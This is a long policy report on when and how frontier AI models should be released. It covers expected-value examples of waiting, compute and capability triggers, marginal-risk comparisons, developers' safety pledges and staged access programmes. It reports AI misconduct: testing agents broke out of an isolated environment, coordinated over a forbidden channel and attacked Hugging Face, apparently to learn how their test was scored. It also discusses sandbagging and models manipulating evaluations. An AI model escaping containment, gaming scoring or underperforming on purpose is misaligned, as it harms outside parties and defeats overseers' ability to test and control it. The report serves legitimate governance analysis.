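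Some people would go further and leave release decisions to developers. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the libertarian writer Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation", under which governments would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but create no new restrictions for AI. A milder demand for evidence helped to stop SB 1047, a California bill aimed at severe harms from the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. This was true, but it is little guide to the risks of later, more capable models, and any evidence available before a first disaster is bound to be indirect.

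The US government chose a form of waiting in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported on open-weight models. NTIA's *Policy Approaches Recommendations* compares three options: restricting the weights, monitoring the models while keeping the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) applied this advice to currently available systems, which left open whether to restrict later ones.

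The agency based its conclusion on marginal risk, meaning the danger added by the open weights themselves rather than the general dangers of AI, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It still wanted the government to act in the meantime, and recommended standards and, where appropriate, compulsory audits and disclosures, according to Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. These are close to the process rules that Casper and colleagues asked for the following year.

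The plan survived only in part. Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the report after he returned to office in January 2025, and Casper and colleagues expected this to threaten a proposed Commerce Department rule that would have required developers to report on their models and computing power. The government kept a testing centre, CAISI, which now examines leading open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, but can do so only after their release. The government's June 2026 order restricted two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

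Monitoring suits hosted models better than open-weight models, which are the ones the agency recommended it for. Once weights are published, testers who find a danger can only warn defenders and perhaps influence the next release. But a US ban on publishing weights would not have stopped the Chinese developers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from publishing theirs.

### Agreeing on the conditions in advance

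People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous may still agree on what to do if it does. This is the idea behind Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop it the year before. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain capability, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if they aren't ready.

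His main example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. The model would cross the tripwire if its advice gave such a person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance more than 10 per cent. The developer could then offer the model only in a form that reliably prevented even determined users from getting that advice. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

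People who expect this capability next year can support the commitment because it would soon require serious protections, and those who think the capability will never arrive can support it because it would require only some testing. Budget rules and disaster plans work similarly. With the commitment in place, testers also know what to look for, and developers have a reason to start on the protections early.

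If-then commitments are harder to apply to open-weight models, because users can remove the protections. In practice, the developer would have to commit to not releasing the weights. The Carnegie Endowment paper leaves open whether that would always be right. Open models bring large benefits, and a risk might be serious enough to justify better safeguards on a hosted model but not to justify withholding an open one.

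A conditional rule must also specify what happens when tests are inconclusive. Under Karnofsky's tripwire, a developer can release a model unless there is evidence that it is dangerous or nearly so. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* instead proposes tiers of open-weight release that depend on demonstrated safety. This puts more of the burden of proof on the developer, so the two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Some companies faced this problem in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards after inconclusive tests of whether the models could help with biological weapons. To allow for doubt, Karnofsky adds a buffer that makes the protections compulsory when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near.

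Developers may also ignore a condition once a model meets it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people writing commitments in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It says that models have now done this, or nearly, without any pause. Nobody made that commitment in 2020, so nobody has broken it, but the example suggests that behaviour which sounds alarming in advance may seem ordinary by the time it arrives. Putting a commitment in writing helps with this only if its author can't easily change it.

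Karnofsky expects voluntary commitments to be too weak without regulation to back them. Until that regulation exists, he suggests a clause that would free a developer from its commitment if a rival without one were close to building a more capable model. The clause is understandable, but it could leave the commitments with little force. Leading developers are often only months apart, so one of them could claim much of the time that a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Karnofsky also accepts that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents, and that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

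### A worked example of the value of waiting

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the choice depends on whether a release can be undone. A developer has a new model and two periods in which to use it. The model brings a benefit b = 10 in each period it is available. With probability p, the model is dangerous and releasing it causes damage D = 1,000. If the developer waits one period, the developer learns for certain whether the model is dangerous.

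Take open weights first, where the developer cannot undo a release.

| | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 − 1,000 = −980 | 20 − 1,000p |
| Wait one period | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0, because the developer never releases it | 10(1 − p) |

Waiting is better on average when b(1 − p) > 2b − pD. This simplifies to pD > b(1 + p). The left side is the average damage that waiting avoids. The right side is the average benefit that waiting gives up, which is the first period's benefit and, if the model proves dangerous, the second period's as well. With these numbers, the condition is 1,000p > 10 + 10p, or p > 10/990. The developer should therefore wait if it thinks there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the model is dangerous.

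This example illustrates Arrow, Fisher and Henry's point. Immediate release has a positive average result if p is below 2 per cent. At 1.5 per cent it is worth 20 − 15 = 5, so a developer that compared releasing the model now with never releasing it would release it now. But waiting is worth 10 × 0.985 = 9.85, nearly twice as much.

Now suppose the model is hosted, and the provider can withdraw it after 5 per cent of the damage, a loss of 50. If the provider releases the model now, it gains 10 in the first period whether or not the model is dangerous. In the second period it gains another 10 if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, the provider loses 50 and withdraws it. The average is 10 + 10(1 − p) − 50p. Waiting is still worth 10(1 − p), so it is better only when 50p > 10, which means p is above 20 per cent.

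In the open-weights case, if a rival will release a similar model anyway and cause 80 per cent of the damage, the developer's restraint prevents only the remaining 200. Waiting is better when 200p > 10(1 + p), or p > 10/190, which is about 5 per cent.

| Case | Damage that waiting prevents if the model is dangerous | Waiting wins when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 1,000 | About 1% |
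| Hosted model, withdrawn after 5% of the damage | 50 | 20% |
| Open weights, with a rival causing 80% of the damage anyway | 200 | About 5% |
| Hosted model, with a rival causing 80% of the smaller damage anyway | 10 | Never |

In the last case, waiting prevents damage of at most 10 and costs a certain benefit of 10, so it can't come out ahead.

Nobody could say whether p for a new model was 1 per cent or 5 per cent, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about such estimates. It is easier to find out whether the developer still controls the weights and how far behind its rivals are. In this example, whether the developer controls the weights changes the answer twentyfold. Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent should oppose publishing the weights but accept a hosted release, as long as the provider can withdraw the model in time.

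### Waiting when a whole economy adopts AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology like AI. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back.

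Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one is mildly good news. If μ is the probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, and λ is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, μ changes over time according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds μ × λ × η × loss. η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the loss is the present value of the damage plus the output the old technology would have produced.

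In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent probability of a disaster (μ) and assume that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors can't switch back to the old technology, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. The best policy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

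When the damage a technology could do is large, a better version should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when the gains keep growing for a long time, a short delay gives up only a small part of them. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Taxes on use could correct this. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and makes riskier sectors wait until the technology has a longer track record. They show that some version of the sandbox is always better than no regulation, as long as companies in each sector bear less than the full damage.

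I would not use the 40- and 60-year figures to decide when to release a particular model. The example assumes that the new technology starts no better than the old one, which improves by 2 per cent a year. Even after 20 years, the slower version of the new technology is only about 13 per cent more productive than the old one. A frontier model might have a far larger advantage on the day it is released. The example also assumes a single planner who decides for every sector, with no foreign rivals or copied weights. The idea of starting where a mistake would do the least damage is easier to apply.

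### What these models leave out

Both models assume that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. In practice they have to test for it, and tests miss some dangers. Suppose that in the open-weight example the test catches only half of dangerous models and clears the rest. The risk above which the developer should hold back then doubles, from about 1 per cent to 2 per cent. At 2 per cent an immediate release is worth nothing on average, so having such a weak test is barely better than choosing between releasing the model and shelving it without one. A delay is worth much more if somebody uses it to run a good test.

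Some harms may show up only when many people use a model. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning doesn't depend on how widely a technology spreads, but they acknowledge that people might learn about misuse or safe use from early adoption. If so, people would learn less under a complete ban than from a small trial with users whom the provider can watch and cut off.

The 20 per cent figure for hosted models also depends on the provider noticing the harm. A provider can see what users ask but may never learn what they did with the answers, and someone who breaks into a company has good reason to hide it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the provider misses the harm, leaves the model running and lets the full damage of 1,000 occur. Waiting is then better only below about 7 per cent, instead of 20. Poor monitoring therefore removes much of the advantage of hosting, although 7 per cent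 is still well above the 1 per cent for published weights.

Delay also gives defenders time to prepare, which makes restrictions more useful than the example suggests. In the open-weight case with a rival, waiting prevented damage of only 200, because the rival caused the other 800. If defenders used the extra time to halve the rival's damage to 400, waiting would prevent 600, and the threshold above which waiting is better would fall from 5 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. This works only if defenders prepare, and probably only if the developer gives some of them the restricted model or at least tells them what it can find.

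The benefit lost by waiting could be much larger than 10, since a model might help to find a treatment or fix a serious flaw in widely used software. If b were 100 and the open-weight case were otherwise unchanged, waiting would be better only above 100/900, or about 11 per cent. Some of these losses are also permanent. A patient who dies during a six-month delay doesn't benefit from the model's later release, and a hospital can't undo a break-in through a flaw that the model would have found. The irreversibility argument therefore applies to restrictions as well as to releases, and a government that uses it should count the permanent losses from both.

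## Triggers set before release: training compute, tested capabilities and comparisons

Restricting a model before it does harm requires a trigger that can be measured beforehand. Laws and company policies mostly rely on the computing power used in training, the model's results on tests of dangerous abilities, or a comparison with models people can already use. When a model passes the threshold for one of these measures, its developer must act, for example by reporting to a regulator, adding safeguards or delaying the release.

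| | Training compute | Tested capabilities | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone measures | Arithmetic operations during training | Performance on dangerous tasks, plus expert judgement | The risk a model adds to what is already available |
| Who measures it | The developer, which reports to a regulator | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Usually the developer |
| When it can fire | Before or during training | Once there is a model to test | Usually just before release |
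| How it tends to fail | Capable models stay under the line | Tests understate an ability or settle nothing | Small increases add up |

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Only active parameters count, because many large models use just part of their network for any one token.

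A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 4 per cent below California's of 10²⁶. The developer would cross the EU threshold about a tenth of the way through training. If fine-tuning, which California also counts, added another 10 per cent, the total would reach 1.06 × 10²⁶ and exceed California's threshold.

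Crossing either threshold creates duties for the developer but doesn't block a release. The EU's AI Act requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks. Unless the provider can show that the model poses no "systemic risk", it must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 requires developers to publish a report by the time they release the model, and places further duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, as did a US export rule of 2025.

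In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler propose using training compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, with capability tests as a supplement. Compute is easy to count and roughly tracks what models can do. It also depends on expensive hardware, so the filter spares small developers. A developer knows its planned compute before training starts, so it can prepare for a review. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), De Mooy wants the US government to give developers this kind of notice. The government's current threshold for review is classified.

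The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted". Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A developer can also distil a stronger model into a smaller one that stays under the threshold, or fine-tune an existing model using typically less than 1 per cent of its original training compute.

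The thresholds also ignore compute used after training, and newer models can use more of it by working on a problem for longer before answering. Running the 400-billion-parameter model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Reaching the UK AI Security Institute's limit of 100 million tokens for one simulated attack would therefore take 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of the training total. Someone could use a thousand times that much on one target and still use less than a thousandth of the training total.

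*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computing while a model is being used could make one below the training-compute threshold as powerful as models above it. This has limits, since someone who gave a model of GPT-4's ability 100,000 times the usual compute probably couldn't make good use of most of it without a lot of research. Still, regulators can't easily close the gap by counting this compute too, because the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model.

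A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶. Regulators could raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, but they would then stop checking models as capable as those they used to check. Those models would be no safer than before, although society might be better at coping with them.

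Hooker's criticism is strongest against a law that relies on compute alone. It is much weaker against Heim and Koessler's proposed filter, as long as regulators can also examine dangerous models below the compute threshold. The European Commission can do this because the AI Act lets it designate such a model itself. California's definition has no similar provision.

In late 2026 OpenAI suggested that developers agree on shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it reflects what training achieves rather than what goes into it. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. Using less compute would not by itself exempt an efficient small model from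 such a threshold.

But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Perplexity might help one company track its own progress, but it isn't ready to serve as a threshold for all developers.

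### Tested capabilities

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, released in 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves AI. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. It also needs them while developing a Critical model (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025).

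For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

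*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It adds that a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. This is a fair criticism of the High level, since ten skilled attackers each working five times faster may be as dangerous as an automated system.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. While still unsure, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. More than three weeks later, on 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the definition of Critical, which it had published less than 17 months earlier.

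Two of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concern chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic safety report, uses the company's short names for them, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

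Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise now needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model would let the team design and deploy the weapon without such a specialist, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

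Anthropic doesn't treat crossing either CB-1 or CB-2 as a reason to withhold a model. It concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, and gave partners access to it with safeguards. For models that cross CB-2, it plans to apply safeguards at least as strong to a wider range of requests. It also recommends that the whole industry protect the weights of such models at roughly RAND's fourth security level, which should withstand routine operations by the leading cyber powers, but it doesn't promise to do this alone.

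The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although concern about them prompted the June 2026 order against Anthropic's own models. OpenAI has such a threshold, so a government that relied on developers' own triggers would get warnings about different dangers from different companies.

Both of the thresholds that Anthropic's models are now approaching have changed in 2026. In April, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model reached CB-2 if it significantly helped, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, the weapon has only had to be as destructive as COVID-19, but the model has had to replace a specialist rather than just help the team. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, but a model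 that made such a team much faster without replacing a specialist might have met the old definition and not the new one.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research changed in April and again in July. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Since July, the pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace it has seen before. If human-driven progress halved and AI made up the difference, AI would have doubled the pace, but overall progress would be no faster than before, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic acknowledges that it has found this threshold hard to define.

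### Why tests can give the wrong answer

A tester may fail to bring out an ability that a model has, a problem researchers call under-elicitation. Anthropic (2026) admits in a public log of its policy versions that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the effect was probably small, but repeated attempts can make a large difference. If a model writes a working exploit in one of ten attempts on average, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. An attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and can easily check which attempt worked.

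A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, for example by deliberately performing poorly, which researchers call "sandbagging". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists sandbagging among the risks that OpenAI still treats as research topics because it doesn't yet understand them well or have adequate tests. Anthropic doesn't guarantee its conclusions about misaligned models because future models may be better at detecting and manipulating tests. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore more informative than a low one.

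Other tests have become too easy to be useful. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it rewrote its policy in February, reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because someone who can answer questions about a virus may still fail to grow it. Anthropic supported a larger trial in a laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

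Anthropic had the same difficulty with automated research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold in force at the time, but conceded that this was becoming hard to show and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process behind it was breaking down.

Both companies have added safeguards after inconclusive tests, which is sensible when the safeguard is a classifier that blocks a few dangerous requests. Stopping training or withholding a model costs a company much more, so it is likely to want better evidence than these tests provide before doing either.

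### Comparisons with models already available

A model's test result means little unless we know what people could already do without the model. If a model explains how to culture a bacterium, a textbook may explain it just as well. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds. The assessor identifies a specific threat, considers how serious it already is and what defences exist, looks for evidence of what the model adds, considers how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the misuse studies they examined left out some of these steps.

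Judging a model by how much it adds to existing risk prevents governments from restricting it for providing information that anyone can find in a library. But companies can then use each release to justify the next. Suppose a rule allows any model that adds less than 10 per cent to the existing risk. Ten successive releases that each add just under 10 per cent would all pass, and together they would raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰). Competition makes this easier, since each company can point to a rival's latest model.

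In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, which was then the company's most capable model and available only to selected partners. A public model that is no more capable than a restricted one can still give the public a great deal of new ability. The comparison therefore could not establish that Opus 4.8's marginal risk was low, although Anthropic also ran other tests.

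For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) used a better baseline, Fable 5, which was on general release, and found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall. But Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, that Opus 5 was ahead on some tests, so an overall comparison could hide an advantage in the one field that matters. thezvi thinks Opus 5 was weaker than Fable 5 at cyberattacks and biology, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training.

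The reports also show risk rising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk of the model itself acting against people's intentions as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The Opus 4.8 report, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, rates the same risk as "very low", but higher than for any model before Mythos Preview. A rule based only on the latest step would miss these small increases from a low starting point, which Anthropic reports openly.

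A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 compares what a team could do with the model to what it could do with the best AI of 2023, so later releases can't raise the threshold. But a fixed baseline eventually stops showing whether a restriction would help. If anyone can already download a model with the same ability, restricting the next one will prevent little harm, even if both are far more dangerous than anything available in 2023. A regulator could use the fixed baseline to decide when to prepare defences, and a baseline of currently available models to decide whether to withhold a particular model.

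OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is the same as in the previous section's worked example, where a rival's release reduced the damage that restraint could prevent. However, this rule also means that the least careful developer can lower the standard for others.

### How early a trigger has to fire

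A capability trigger has to be set below the dangerous level. This gives reviewers time to examine a model, and developers and defenders time to fix what the reviewers find, before models become dangerous. If capability doubles every four months and the review and repairs take three months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, during that work. The trigger then has to be at 1/1.7, or about 60 per cent, of the dangerous level.

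A finished model doesn't improve while it waits for a review, unless its developer keeps training it or finds better ways to use it. The growth comes from later models, including those of rivals. In general, the trigger should be set at 2^(−L/d) times the dangerous level, where L is the time needed and d is the doubling time. Estimates of the doubling time vary. Mozilla's report put it at 5.5 months for the length of task that closed models can handle.

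| Time needed for review and repair | Capability doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 79% | 84% | 88% |
| 3 months | 50% | 59% | 69% |
| 6 months | 25% | 35% | 47% |
| 12 months | 6% | 13% | 22% |

The safe trigger also depends on the time between tests. If a developer tests its models every three months, a model could pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. If repairs then take another three months, the safe trigger falls from about 60 to 35 per cent. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval left too little time for good tests. With six months between tests and three months of repairs, the safe trigger would be 21 per cent.

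These percentages make sense only on a scale where doubling has a clear meaning, such as the length of task a model can complete. If the danger begins with tasks that take an expert 20 hours, the trigger should be set at about 12 hours. The percentages don't suit test scores, because scores can't go above 100 per cent and the last few points may be the hardest to gain.

Capability also tends to increase in jumps. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If the danger had begun at 76 per cent, a trigger set at 60 per cent of that score, or about 46 per cent, would not have fired in August, and by November the dangerous model would already have existed. OpenAI sensibly responded by preparing for every new model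 as though it might reach the High level.

Anthropic's original policy called for a margin of this kind, equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better training methods. The company later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that margin. It removed the figure from its policy in 2024 because it couldn't predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold.

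An early trigger also applies to safe models. If it is set at 35 per cent of the dangerous level and capability doubles every four months, it takes effect about six months before models reach that level, and all the models in between are safe by assumption. A ban on these models would be hard to justify. A low trigger is much easier to defend if it only requires tests and preparation, with a higher trigger for restrictions on release.

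### Harm before release

Most of these triggers are meant to take effect before a model's public release, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents, which are models that use software tools to work through tasks in many steps. These agents, built on an unreleased OpenAI model, were in what the company believed was an isolated environment, but they broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

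METR, which tests AI models, investigated the breach and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

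A rule that takes effect at release could not have prevented this breach, because OpenAI hadn't released the model. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI designated no model as Critical until September. That model, Astra, was not involved in the breach. The attack also didn't depend on anyone copying the weights, which earlier sections treated as the main way to lose control of a model. The model reached outside systems while running on OpenAI's servers.

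OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused on its most important training runs and its staff's use of the models, and had not covered every test in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all such tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

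Developers have begun checking models earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it, to make sure it wouldn't damage internal systems. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has not yet turned this into a formal framework.

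The advantage of training compute over the other triggers is that it can be applied before the model exists. A regulator could require secure test environments and monitoring as soon as a developer plans a very large training run, without knowing what the model will be able to do.

### Whether developers keep to their triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best test of whether a company will keep a promise to stop, because Anthropic publishes every version. From 2023, the company pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version allowed it to deploy or store a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were in place.

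Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. It argued that unclear test results had made it hard to persuade others to act, that US politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It added that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

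Under the policy, Anthropic now promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own fall short of them.

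Neither situation is likely to occur often. OpenAI and Anthropic reached similar cyber capabilities in the same month in 2026, and a company rarely has clear evidence about a rival's unreleased work. "Highly capable" also refers to the threshold for automated AI research, so Anthropic has not promised to delay a model that crosses only CB-2. Anthropic keeps the right to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so, but it would make that decision at the time.

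Anthropic's concern about rivals is reasonable, and the catch-up times in this report support it. But a pledge to stop matters most when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew this pledge because it expected to be in that position.

Triggers that required less have a better record. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, before it was certain its models needed them, and says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers. The lapses it reported in 2024 were mostly small, such as finishing a set of tests three days late.

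Both companies have also accepted delays that their policies did not clearly require. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had already broken into another company, so they are better evidence that developers respond to harm than that developers follow triggers set beforehand.

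The law now gives some of these commitments more force. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both this requirement and the EU's code of practice, while Anthropic keeps a compliance document separate from its voluntary policy. But developers still write these frameworks themselves, and under the California law they can change them without anyone's permission. If a change is material, they have to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

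## How staged release works

When a model meets a trigger, its developer can still release it in stages, first giving a small group access, then letting more people in after seeing what happens. Anthropic and OpenAI both used staged release in 2026 for models whose hacking ability worried them, and OpenAI had tried an early version in 2019.

### The parts of a stage

To define a stage, a developer has to decide who gets access, which functions they can use, what to monitor, how long the stage will last and what must be true before the next one begins. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is unusually specific about who gets access and which functions they can use. It lets verified security professionals use the company's strongest models with fewer of the usual blocks, and it has had three tiers since 6 October.

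| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Organisations whose core work is testing defences by attacking them | Organisations with authority to test the most critical systems |
| What it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
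| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Anthropic checks applicants' identities and requires organisations to confirm that they have security measures such as multi-factor authentication. It records what most participants do with the models so that it can spot misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It forbids certain uses, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, in every tier, and it can narrow or withdraw anyone's access.

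Developers tend to be vaguer about how long a stage will last and what would end it. A fixed end date is easy to plan around, but it may arrive before anyone has learned what they needed to know. Ending the stage only when the model meets a condition avoids that problem, provided the condition is precise enough that a model could fail it.

### What a stage is for

A developer may stage a release to learn from early use, give defenders a head start, or keep the option of withdrawing the model, and these goals have different requirements.

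For developers to learn from a staged release, early users must do the kinds of things later users will do, and there must be enough time to act on the results. Trusted partners can show what a model can do, but they reveal much less about how a hostile stranger would get around its safeguards. Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its public release in June 2026. Partners had used Mythos Preview for two months, but they could hardly have found this problem because Anthropic built those safeguards for the public version.

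Staged release gives defenders a head start only if the early users include people who can repair the software and the model can find flaws that attackers can't yet find. The repairs also have to reach the software's users before attackers get comparable capabilities.
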